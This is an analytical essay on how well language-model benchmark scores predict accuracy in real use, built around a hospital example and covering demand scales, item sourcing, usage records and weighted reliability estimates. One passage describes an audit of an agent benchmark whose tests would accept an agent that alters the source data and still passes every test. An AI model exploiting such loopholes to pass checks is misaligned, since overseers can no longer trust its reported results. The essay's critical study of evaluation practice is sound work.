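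*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) compares one language model's results on four benchmarks that their makers all present as tests of reasoning. The model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy part of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the hard part of OlymMATH. A reader who saw only the 56% average, labelled "reasoning", would not know how poorly the model did on the hard part of OlymMATH.

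### Equal scores, different behaviour

Underspecification is a different problem, and it can arise even if no subgroup in the test scores badly. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models with equally good test scores. The test gives no reason to prefer one of these models, but they may behave differently on inputs unlike those in the test.

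D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed used in training, the arbitrary number that sets a model's starting point. On the standard test they all scored close to 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The standard scores were almost useless for predicting which models would do best on the pixelated images.

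They found the same thing in ten models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models performed almost identically on the usual test images, but diverged on photographs from a type of camera not in their training data. They also trained versions of BERT, an early language model, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. The versions scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but differed substantially in how much they relied on stereotypes about men's and women's jobs.

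How far this applies to today's language models is uncertain. D'Amour and colleagues studied smaller models, each tuned for a single task, and a company that trains a frontier model is unlikely to repeat the run 50 times to see how much the results vary. But equal scores on one test don't guarantee equal scores on another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, for example, tied on HLE-Diamond's reasoning questions but not on its knowledge questions. They differ in far more than a random seed, so the gap doesn't prove underspecification in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, but a buyer who compared the models on reasoning alone would miss it.

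Scoring rules can also make different work look equal. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, examined all 25 public integration tasks in APEX-SWE, a benchmark for AI agents that write software. In 13 of them, an agent could alter the source data and still pass every test. In one task, the agent must write a script that uploads a table of users. Six tests check that the script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the uploaded rows with the original table. Two agents could therefore both get perfect scores even if only one uploaded the right data. The audit shows what the tests would accept, not how often agents submit such work.

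### Profiling by what an item demands

Zhou and colleagues offer an alternative to profiles by subject. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), describes each item by the abilities it requires. Of its 18 scales, eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover broad areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty (how unusual the item is and how long it would take a person). A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess.

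Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a written description and three example items for every level. In one classic puzzle, Sally looks for a marble where she left it because she didn't see Anne move it. This puzzle may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o assigned the levels for 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample, discussed their differences and agreed on a level for each item. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

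The researchers then ran 15 language models on the items and plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand. To isolate one scale, they used only items on which no other demand was higher. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it would succeed half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural sciences. Unlike a factor score or Epoch AI's index, this figure doesn't depend on which other models are in the study, and adding harder items to the test should leave it roughly unchanged.

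The annotations also show what benchmarks measure. Zhou and colleagues count a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if its items cover a wide enough range of levels on that ability's scale. By this standard, MMLU-Pro, which its makers present as a test of knowledge and reasoning, is sensitive only to knowledge of applied sciences. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, is sensitive mainly to the ability to find the relevant details in a long text. Zhou and colleagues treat such mixtures of abilities as a flaw, but they might be an advantage for a hospital, since calculations on a ward also begin with finding the right numbers in a patient's notes.

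The most relevant result for untested fields is how well the demand levels predict success. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to estimate the probability of a correct answer from an item's demand levels. They tested it on items left out of its training, including items from tasks and benchmarks that were left out entirely. The table gives averages across the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates.

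| Items to predict | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

A plain accuracy score has an AUC of 0.5 here, because it assigns every item the same chance of success. On new benchmarks, the demand-based program also beat two predictors that used the question's text, which had AUCs of 0.69 and 0.48. This is evidence that knowing what a question demands helps predict success on unfamiliar material more than a list of subject scores can.

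But predictions become less accurate with distance from the training data, especially for reasoning models. In the preprint of the study, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report an AUC on new benchmarks of 0.83 for GPT-4o but 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model they tested. They attribute this to missing combinations of demands in the 20 benchmarks and a shortage of items hard enough to make the best models fail. They expect better coverage to close the gap but haven't yet shown that it does.

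Suppose the hospital used such a program to flag risky questions for a pharmacist to check. If the program's risk scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, the pharmacist would have to check about 95 of the day's 200 questions at an AUC of 0.75, or about 62 at 0.84, to catch eight of the expected ten errors. This checking might be worth doing, but two errors a day would still get through.

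The scales are also too coarse for the hospital's purpose. Medicine shares a single knowledge scale with law, education, business, agriculture and most of engineering, so a model strong in law and weak in pharmacy could have the same ability score as one with the opposite strengths. Ability is defined as the level of demand at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, but a hospital would need to know the much lower level at which it almost never fails.

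The published profiles are also old. The ADeLe Team developed this version of the scales by March 2025 and acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since and that the scales will need higher levels to measure them. The "new" benchmarks in the study were collections of prepared test items with known answers, so the results don't show how well the method would predict success on questions that nurses type during a shift.

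## Do benchmark items resemble the requests a deployed model receives?

The hospital's most direct way to learn how often its assistant will be right would be to have pharmacists check its answers to a random sample of staff questions. The sample would contain each kind of question roughly as often as staff ask it, and some questions would be vague or badly typed. Accuracy on the sample would estimate accuracy on the wards, subject to sampling error. Benchmark designers rarely choose items this way, because they usually have no record of users' requests and most want to compare models, which calls for different items. So the hospital needs to know how benchmark items differ from its own operational profile, and whether the difference makes its 95% too high or too low.

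### How designers obtain items

Many items come from exams for people, such as the medical licensing questions in MMLU. Exam writers try to cover a syllabus, so a rare poisoning and a common painkiller might get one question each, even if nurses ask about the painkiller every day and the poisoning once in a career. The writers also supply all the facts a candidate needs and make sure one answer is clearly best. A nurse's question to a deployed model may lack some of the facts or have no clearly best answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. AIME, an exam that bans calculators, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it would not predict how the model copes with larger numbers.

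Other designers start from textbooks, websites or official documents. *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) has 480 questions for 116 US occupations, built from the publications of regulators, licensing boards and professional bodies. One question is about the limit a vet should keep to for anaesthetic gas in the air (2 parts per million over an hour). Vets are supposed to know this limit, but the source document doesn't show how often they need to look it up. *ORQA* divides its questions among groups of occupations by each group's total pay, rather than by how many questions its members ask.

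Designers can also commission experts to write questions, as Humanity's Last Exam did. Experts tend to write questions that they find instructive or difficult, and few would submit the dull ones they answer several times a week. Commissioned work tasks have a similar limitation. *SQBench* (2026), a test of 220 tasks in finance, industry, healthcare and public administration, describes its tasks as abstractions of work patterns and warns that they are not a statistically representative sample.

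Filtering then changes the mix of questions again. Suppose the hospital logged 1,000 real questions and every current model got the same 800 right. A designer who wanted to compare models would drop those 800, because they don't distinguish between models, and keep the other 200. A model that got 150 of the 200 right would score 75% on this benchmark, although it got 95% of the logged questions right. The filters used to build MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam also removed questions that models tended to get right.

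Designers also drop questions that are hard to mark, which can instead make the score too high. Suppose the model's 50 errors were all on questions that lacked a vital detail, such as the patient's weight, where it guessed instead of asking. A designer who removed all such questions because they have no single correct answer would report an accuracy of 100%. So the hospital can't tell whether its 95% is too high or too low. The error bars on a benchmark score don't include this kind of bias, and adding more items chosen in the same way doesn't reduce it.

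### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues checked how common these practices are. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189. A small language model then screened out off-topic papers, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445 of the remaining 522. For each benchmark the reviewers recorded what it was supposed to measure, where its items came from, how it scored answers and what its designers claimed. Most papers had only one main reviewer. On 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate.

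About two thirds of the benchmarks combined several sources of items, so these shares add up to more than 100%:

| Source of items | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Written by hand for the benchmark | 43.3% |
| Existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Human exams and other existing material | 38.2% |
| Generated by language models | 31.2% |

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a plain-language question into a working database query. Representative tasks, a category that includes exam-style science questions, appeared in 36.9%. Another 40.7% used at least some artificial tasks, such as reading an invented conversation and working out what each speaker believes.

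Just over half of the benchmarks in the review (55.2%) used at least some targeted sampling, in which designers define a space of tasks and deliberately pick items from it. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 7.0% relied on it alone. Bean and colleagues give inconsistent figures for convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data is easy to get. In their results, 12.3% of benchmarks relied on it entirely and another 27.0% partly, but in their recommendations they give 27.0% as the total.

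The benchmarks in the 17.1% sampled at random from whatever space their designers defined, so that figure is not the share that sampled users' requests. One of these benchmarks tests whether models can rewrite informal text as academic prose. Its designers drew their passages from Semantic Scholar, an index of research papers, and those passages may differ a lot from the drafts that students and researchers paste into a chatbot.

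Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered some evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as a designer's suggestion that a benchmark captured users' intentions better than earlier ones, so the share with strong evidence is probably lower. The hospital would care most about comparisons between the benchmark and a more realistic setting, which 31.2% of the papers included.

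Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define what they are measuring, keep other abilities from affecting the score, choose representative items, state the limits of reused data, check for contamination, use statistics when comparing models, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. To get representative items, they recommend random or stratified sampling; stratified sampling draws separately from each group of tasks. They also say a small, well-sampled set can be more valid than a large one. For the hospital, 300 questions drawn at random from its own wards could well be a more valid test than all 14,000 in MMLU's test set.

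A designer could follow all eight recommendations and still produce a benchmark that doesn't match what the hospital needs. The recommendations concern how well items represent the tasks the designer set out to cover, and a set of exam topics labeled "clinical knowledge" differs from the questions that come up on a particular ward in a month. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

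Buyers can partly check for themselves whether benchmark items match their intended use. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built *BenchBrowser*, a tool that searches more than 20 benchmark suites for items relevant to a use described in plain language. They point out that a benchmark labelled "poetry" may contain no haikus. The hospital could search for questions on adjusting doses in kidney failure. If it found none, it would know that the profile gives no direct evidence on the topic. Finding 40 would be more encouraging, but wouldn't show that they resemble the questions its nurses ask.

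### Agent benchmarks and the labour market

The largest comparison of benchmarks with work as a whole covers agent benchmarks, in which a model uses a web browser, a desktop or other software to carry out a task in several steps. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 of these benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with O\*NET, a US government database of 1,016 occupations and the activities each involves. A language model matched a sample of 10,288 tasks to O\*NET's categories, and human reviewers agreed with about nine in ten of the matches they checked.

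Together the benchmarks covered 13 of O\*NET's 23 job families (56.5%) and 35 of its 41 general work activities (85.4%). These percentages are generous, because a single matching task is enough for a whole job family to count as covered.

The distribution of tasks is much more uneven than the coverage figures suggest. Computing and mathematics received by far the largest share of the effort, but employ 7.6% of US workers by Wang and colleagues' count. They estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital, so software agents could in principle attempt much of it, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples involved management and 0.3% involved law. Benchmarks also concentrated on the skills of getting information and working with computers, and largely neglected dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern mostly to convenience, since designers prefer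 tasks they can specify easily and check automatically.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites this study for different numbers, reporting that mathematics and coding receive 39.7% of benchmarking effort and account for 3.5% of US jobs. Anthropic puts computing and mathematical occupations at 4% of employment, close to the 3.5% and well below the 7.6%. The difference may come from how each team counted jobs. By any of these figures, agent benchmarks heavily over-represent computing relative to the workforce.

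This result doesn't apply to exam-style benchmarks. Professional Law alone supplies 1,534 of the 14,079 questions in MMLU's test set, or 11%, whereas law accounts for 0.3% of agent examples. Wang and colleagues note that many fields with few agent tasks have plenty of single-step questions. A law firm reading an MMLU profile would therefore find many legal questions, but they would be bar-exam questions rather than requests from clients and colleagues.

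Both kinds of benchmark may omit management. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, sorted 452 public benchmarks of all kinds into O\*NET's 41 general work activities for a bank. Many covered information processing and decision-making, but none covered managerial or physical activities.

### Records of what people ask

The number of people who do a job is a poor guide to how many requests an AI model gets about it. Several companies and research teams have studied the requests themselves. Anthropic (2026), in the June report of its Economic Index, found that computing and mathematical tasks make up roughly 30% of the use of its Claude models. Next to the benchmark shares from Wang and colleagues and from Wan and colleagues, the figures look like this:

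| Occupation group | Agent benchmarks | Claude use | US employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 39.7% | about 30% | 4% |
| Management | 1.4% | 4% | 7% |

Agent benchmarks look badly skewed toward coding when compared with the work done across the workforce, but much less so when compared with what people ask Claude to do. Whether a benchmark is representative therefore depends on whose needs it is supposed to represent. A software company might find the emphasis on coding about right, while a hospital would have little use for it.

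The mix of requests also differs between products. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied a uniform sample of about 100,000 US conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2024. Users mostly wanted to learn or communicate something. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) analysed WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a free ChatGPT service. It found that the arts were most heavily represented, whereas Anthropic had found that computing was. About 47% of the unique English conversations in WildChat related to work.

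Somerstep and colleagues compared their results with Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT use, which OpenAI produced from its own records. That study found a similar share of work-related use in June 2024. The leading work activities included thinking creatively, recording information, making decisions and working with computers, and all but the last were also in WildChat's top ten. The broad categories agree fairly well across the two sources, but a hospital could not use a category as broad as "making decisions and solving problems" to choose test questions.

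Usage also changes over time. Personal conversations make up about 35% of Claude chats on weekdays and nearly 50% at weekends, when people ask more medical questions. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, as on an average day in May, and they had dropped sharply two days later. In Tomlinson and colleagues' data, 20 of 332 possible kinds of user goal made up 75% of activity in the first month, and 28 made up the same share by the ninth. A hospital's questions would presumably shift too, with a flu season or a new group of junior doctors, so even a perfectly representative test would gradually go out of date.

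The product affects the form of a request as much as its subject. In Anthropic's data, a typical chat that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds, while the same job in Claude Code, a tool for programmers, typically takes one prompt. Most benchmark items ask for one answer to one complete question. They represent some uses fairly well, but they poorly represent a conversation in which a nurse starts with half a question and adds the rest when the first answer doesn't help.

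Wan and colleagues tried to build tests directly from such records. They pooled about 4.5 million public conversations, used language models to match them to O\*NET's 2,087 detailed work activities, and looked for activities with at least 50 usable questions. They found 143, or 6.9%. To save money, they had searched only the 200 most promising activities, and they estimated that an exhaustive search would find 806, or 38.6%. By that estimate, today's public records contain too few usable questions to build a 50-question test for any of the remaining three fifths.

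Companies' private records cover more, but not everything. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic's January 2026 index reported usage for only 17.2% of O\*NET's tasks, spread over roughly half of the work activities. To cover the rest, they had a language model play workers in each occupation and write questions those workers might ask. For 20 activities with both real and invented questions, the two sets produced similar model rankings, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

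This supports using invented questions to compare models, but it doesn't show how often a model is right, because the study's scores come from a language model that judges whether each answer is better or worse than a reference model's. If a test does measure accuracy, the hospital could weight the subject scores to match its own mix of requests, but that wouldn't show how the model handles kinds of request that the test left out.

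### Benchmarks that start from real work

Some benchmark designers choose which work to cover before they look for tasks. The best-known attempt is GDPval, which Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. According to Wan and colleagues, the OpenAI team took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output and selected occupations in each that consist mainly of knowledge work, giving priority to those with the largest total pay. Workers in each of the resulting 44 occupations supplied 30 tasks, for a total of 1,320. The tasks require a finished product, such as a legal brief, which experts or models grade.

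GDPval is more realistic than an exam and broader than most agent benchmarks. Of the 43 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined, it covered the largest share of work domains, 47.8%, with only 220 tasks. Wan and colleagues estimate that GDPval's questions cost more than $500,000 to produce, compared with less than $1,000 for their own, but they concede that GDPval's are better.

It still isn't a representative sample of users' requests. Every occupation gets the same number of tasks, and workers contributed the tasks within each occupation, not in proportion to how often they come up. With 30 tasks, a success rate of 80% has a standard error of about 7 points. The emphasis on finished products also suits some users better than others. In Anthropic's data, conversations about pharmacists' tasks are very short, with about a twentieth as much text as those about statistical assistants' tasks.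 Questions to the hospital's assistant would probably be short too, and a model's skill at writing briefs is weak evidence of how well it would answer them.

Benchmark designers who start from real work still have a lot of freedom in choosing tasks, and their choice can decide the result. Somerstep and colleagues contrast GDPval, where models beat human experts more than half the time in certain occupations, with the Remote Labor Index, which uses complex projects from freelancers and where agents could complete fewer than 3% of them. Both tests date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, so neither figure is current. Still, it is fair to say that both tested models of that time on real work.

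The closest thing to a random sample of real requests comes from coding. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) drew 20,000 anonymized sessions at random from a coding agent's traffic in June and July 2026, in roughly equal numbers per day, and identified 14,603 as coding work. They compared these with SWE-bench, a widely used test in which agents resolve reported problems in open-source software. The real requests covered a much wider range of work than SWE-bench, which concentrates on fixing bugs.

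They then selected 300 requests whose mix matched the traffic, and narrowed these to 129. The narrowing kept the mix roughly the same but favoured tasks that separate good agents from bad ones, which reintroduced the filter for difficulty. Real requests also depend on files that the record doesn't fully preserve, so agents had to reconstruct each user's folder from traces of the session. Human reviewers accepted 82.6% of the reconstructions. A hospital could select requests to match its traffic without filtering for difficulty. It would also find the context easier to reconstruct, since a question about a drug interaction may depend on the patient's notes but rarely depends on a folder of files.

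### The case for unrepresentative items

Most benchmarks exist to rank models and expose weaknesses, so their designers have good reason to leave out questions that every model answers correctly. Hudson's method for the bank applies the same principle by weighting each benchmark partly by how far apart the ten best recent models score on it, so a test that they all pass gets almost no weight. Hudson defends public benchmarks as a first screen because new models appear faster than a bank can test them, and each one needs security and legal checks before it can handle internal data. But Hudson also says that any model the bank considered using would need a separate review.

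The hospital could reasonably use a profile in the same way, to choose three or four models for a trial. Rankings also carry over better than scores with ORQA. Across the models tested on both, ORQA and GDPval have a rank correlation of 0.90, although ORQA consists of short factual questions and GDPval of long work products. But the best models correctly answer about 78% to 80% of ORQA's questions for healthcare practitioners and 36% to 43% of those for office and administrative jobs. Estimating reliability requires the easy questions that Hudson's weights would discard, because they may be most of what users ask.

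Another argument is that hard items reveal more than typical ones. If a model gets one typical question in 1,000 wrong, a test of 1,000 typical questions will produce about one error to learn from, while 1,000 hard questions might produce hundreds. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) provides some evidence for this by comparing an established test of customer-service agents with a harder and more varied version. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.82 and 0.94 in nearly every setting on the old test, but between 0.28 and 0.61 on the new one. A company that had seen only the old scores would have missed many of the ways the agent could fail.

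However, the lower scores don't estimate performance in use any better. The new tasks use the agent's tools more evenly, but real airline customers may well make the same few requests most of the time, in which case the old test's uneven mix was more realistic. Hard items show that a failure is possible, but the hospital would also need to know how often the situation that causes it arises.

A model's score on difficult questions is probably, on average, a cautious estimate of its accuracy on ordinary ones. But there are many exceptions, because what is hard for people and what is hard for models can differ, so a high score on hard items doesn't assure the hospital that it can trust the model with everything easier. A model that can explain a rare metabolic disorder may still misread a ward abbreviation. GPT-3 did better at College Medicine than at Elementary Mathematics, and NIST found that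 question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how models performed.

The most serious objection is to records of use, because people stop asking an AI model for things it does badly. Tomlinson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between how often people used Copilot for an activity (on a logarithmic scale) and how often it could help with a substantial part of that activity. They suggest that users have discovered where it helps most.

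Use can also lag behind what models could do. Wan and colleagues simulated workers using a chatbot and identified 7,159 tasks on which it could save at least a quarter of the time. For 79.4% of them, Anthropic's records showed little or no use. A language model estimated these savings, so the exact share is uncertain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis makes up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions, although the scientists Anthropic surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

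This selection could mislead a hospital that relied on the records of its own trial. Suppose that 20 of each day's 200 questions concern children's doses, and the assistant gets half of those right and 98% of the rest. It starts with an overall accuracy of about 93%. After a few bad answers, the nurses learn to phone a pharmacist about children's doses instead, and the recorded accuracy rises to 98% although the model hasn't changed. That figure is correct for the questions experienced staff now ask, but it doesn't apply to a newly hired nurse who hasn't learned what to avoid, or to a second hospital that buys the assistant because of the trial's results.

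The hospital could correct for some of this by also sampling the questions staff ask pharmacists by phone, which include those they have stopped typing into the software. Phone calls are biased too, since they leave out small or embarrassing questions that people would ask software but wouldn't bother a colleague with. But the two records miss different questions, and a test that draws on both would be much closer to the hospital's real demands than the clinical subjects of MMLU.

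## What happens when subject scores are weighted by actual demand?

Pharmacists have to spend time checking the assistant's answers to a random sample of staff questions. The hospital could save time by instead counting how often each subject comes up in its records and recalculating the model's average score to give common subjects more weight.

### The operational profile in software engineering

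The idea comes from John Musa, a software manager at AT&T's Bell Labs. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, Musa (1993) described the operational profile as a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". Engineers divide the system's work into operations, estimate the probability of each, and allocate tests in proportion.

StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, Musa's article for software testers, illustrates this with Fone Follower, a disguised AT&T call-forwarding service. Forwarding a fax made up 17% of use, so it got 85 of the 500 test cases. The testers also ran the operations in random order, at roughly the rates they expected in the field, with adjustments for critical operations. Use can be very concentrated. In a version of the example from slides by Musa (1999), three operations account for half of all use.

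Testing in proportion to use makes sense because faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a classic study of nine IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A raw count of a model's wrong answers is misleading in the same way, because users may rarely ask some of the questions.

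### The weighted average

For a language model with subject scores, the calculation is

expected accuracy = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*a*ₖ

where *w* is a subject's share of demand, *a* is the model's accuracy on it, and the shares add up to 1. Zhao gives the equivalent formula for failures, but sums over individual demands rather than subjects. That is a much stricter requirement, since it takes into account which requests within a subject are common.

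Every benchmark average weights its subjects, whether it counts every question or every subject equally. A hospital that relies on such an average assumes, probably without noticing, that its staff ask about each subject in proportion to those weights.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use two reading tests to show how much the weights can matter. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H has multiple-choice questions from high-school exams. One model scores 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H, and another scores 90% and 84%. The table shows each model's weighted accuracy as RACE-H's share of demand rises.

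| RACE-H's share of demand | Model with 90.9% and 55.2% | Model with 90% and 84% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 51.7% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

The example is useful only for showing the arithmetic, because both of its models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were superseded long ago and the paper gives inconsistent rankings for RACE-H. GPT-4o is last of four models in the table of scores but second in the description of the figure.

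When some demand moves from one subject to another, the total changes by the share that moved times the gap between the two scores. Moving 80% of demand lowers the uneven model's total by 29 points and the even model's by 5, so knowing the operational profile matters most for models with uneven accuracy across subjects. The total always stays between the lowest and highest subject scores. If a model scored at least 90% in every subject the hospital needs, and those scores held for the hospital's own questions, the hospital could expect at least 90% overall without knowing its mix of questions.

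### Adding uncertainty with HIP-LLM

The weighted average treats each subject score as exact. HIP-LLM, the method Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose, also accounts for uncertainty in the scores. The analyst groups related subdomains into domains and records, for each subdomain, the number of items, *N*, and the number the model got right, *C*. In the paper's experiments, the coding domain contains two programming benchmarks, and the reasoning domain contains BoolQ and RACE-H.

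The next step is partial pooling, which lets the subdomains in a domain share information. The method assumes that their accuracies scatter around a common mean *μ*, and a second number, *ν*, describes how tightly they cluster. For given values of *μ* and *ν*, the estimate for a subdomain is

(*C* + *νμ*)/(*N* + *ν*)

so pooling works as if the model had answered *ν* extra items at the domain's average rate. Suppose that *μ* is 85% and *ν* is 50. A subdomain in which the model got 12 of 20 items right would have an estimate of 78% rather than 60%, but one with 600 right out of 1,000 would only move to 61%. In practice the method infers *μ* and *ν* from the results of the whole domain.

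Pooling makes estimates from small samples less erratic, but it can also hide a weak subject. If the model's true accuracy in the small subdomain is 60%, the pooled estimate is 18 points too high. When a subject has no items, the formula returns *μ*. Pharmacy would therefore be assigned the average of the other clinical subjects, which is the same inference as the argument from breadth.

HIP-LLM doesn't pool across domains. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues justify this by arguing that coding and law rely on different skills, so failures in one provide little information about the other. That is hard to reconcile with the strong common factor in models' scores, though an analyst who disagrees can put both under one larger domain.

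A Bayesian method also needs a prior, which describes what the analyst believed before seeing the results. An analyst using HIP-LLM gives a range of priors instead of one. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads three times in ten tosses. A prior equivalent to having already seen two heads and two tails gives an estimate of 0.36 for the chance of heads. If each of those imaginary counts can vary from one to three, the estimate ranges from 0.29 to 0.43. The paper prints a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which leaves out the most lopsided priors. The choice of prior matters a lot here because there are only ten tosses, and it would hardly matter with thousands.

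The method then applies the usage weights, first to the subdomains within each domain and then to the domains. This produces a range of estimates for *p*, the probability that the model handles a random request correctly. For a run of *n* separate requests, the method calculates the expected value of *pⁿ* under each prior. The lowest and highest results are bounds on the chance that the model handles, say, the next 20 requests without a failure. In the experiments, the bounds were furthest apart at around six requests and then drew together because a long run without failure was very unlikely under every prior. Closer bounds on a long run therefore don't mean that the analyst knows the model's accuracy any better.

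### The profile that HiBayES leaves implicit

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute had already developed the nested structure and partial pooling in *HiBayES*, but their method has no explicit operational profile. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same four benchmarks and estimated its accuracy at 47% in coding (1,257 items) and 84% in reasoning (6,768 items). They object to a plain average over all the items because reasoning dominates it merely by having more items. Their own overall estimate falls midway between the estimates for the two domains.

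The midpoint is also a choice of weights, since it is the right figure for someone whose requests are half coding and half reasoning:

| Assumed mix | Share of coding | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every item counts equally | 16% | 78% |
| Both domains count equally | 50% | about 66% |
| An imaginary programmer | 90% | 51% |

The model has a true overall accuracy only once somebody specifies its use, so none of these figures is the true one. Luettgau and colleagues are right that the number of items is a poor reason to give reasoning more weight, but weighting the domains equally is no better justified unless users' demand is spread equally across them. HIP-LLM's main advance is that it requires the analyst to state the weights, so others can dispute them.

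Better statistical methods still help with the uncertainty. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, which uses the HiBayES software, reports that methods that ignore the grouping of items give biased estimates and can make models appear to differ when they don't. But reducing this bias doesn't correct an estimate based on the wrong mix of requests.

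HIP-LLM's published results share this limitation. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no real usage data, so they mostly set the weights by dataset size, which put coding at 14.9% and reasoning at 85.1%. Zhao, who also worked on HIP-LLM, says its operational profiles were illustrative and not measured.

The arithmetic supports weighting, but the experiments don't show that correct weights bring much benefit. In one, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues simulated a system with a known accuracy of 58.6%. With 1,900 items, switching from dataset-size weights to the true ones cut the error of a simple Bayesian method from 1.3 points to 0.8. With 19,000 items, the same switch raised the error from 0.5 points to 0.7. The wrong weights happened to give nearly the right overall accuracy in this system, so there was little to correct, and chance could easily explain the increase. Two of HIP-LLM's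 reported medians also lie outside their 90% intervals, so at least some of the figures must be wrong.

### Demand that no subject covers

The weighted average needs a score for every subject that staff ask about. Suppose that a share *u* of demand belongs to no tested subject, and that the model's weighted accuracy on the rest is *A*. The model might get all of the untested requests wrong or all of them right, so its total accuracy can be anywhere from

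(1 − *u*)*A* to (1 − *u*)*A* + *u*

Suppose 30% of the questions to the hospital's assistant are about things the benchmark doesn't cover, such as drug interactions and how to prepare an infusion. If the 95% holds for the other 70%, the assistant's overall accuracy is between 66.5% and 96.5%. At 200 questions a day, it would give between 7 and 67 wrong answers.

This range is always *u* wide, here 30 points, however many items the benchmark has. If sampling error puts the score on the covered questions anywhere from 92% to 97%, the range only widens to between 64% and 98%. Sampling error is a small part of the uncertainty, so a larger benchmark on the same subjects would barely narrow the range.

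The lower bound is very pessimistic, because nobody expects a model that scores 95% on clinical questions to get every question about infusions wrong. If the hospital assumed instead that the model would get at least 70% of the untested questions right, the total would be at least 87.5%. That assumption might well be reasonable, but the estimate would then depend on the hospital's judgement rather than on the benchmark. The hospital could also work backwards from a target. To reach 90% overall, the model would have to get about 78% of the untested questions right, and the hospital can ask its pharmacists whether they find that plausible.

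The upper bound can be more useful. If the hospital required 97% accuracy, and the 95% on covered questions were exact, it could reject the assistant without further testing, because even perfect answers to the untested questions would raise the total to only 96.5%. The hospital could not accept the assistant at that standard based on the covered subjects alone, since even a perfect score there would guarantee only 70% accuracy overall.

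A small test of the missing subjects would greatly narrow the range. If pharmacists checked the assistant's answers to 100 randomly chosen questions from the uncovered 30% and found 85 correct, the estimate of overall accuracy would be 92%, and sampling error in the new test would put it between roughly 90% and 94%. The hospital would learn more from these 100 questions than from thousands of additional benchmark items on subjects it already has scores for.

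### Differences within a subject

Even with complete coverage and exact weights, the calculation assumes that a subject's benchmark items are as hard for the model, on average, as the real requests in that subject. If they aren't, weighting can't correct the error, because it only changes how much each score counts. For example, if the model's accuracy on real requests is 10 points below its benchmark score in every subject, the weighted average will be 10 points too high whatever the weights are.

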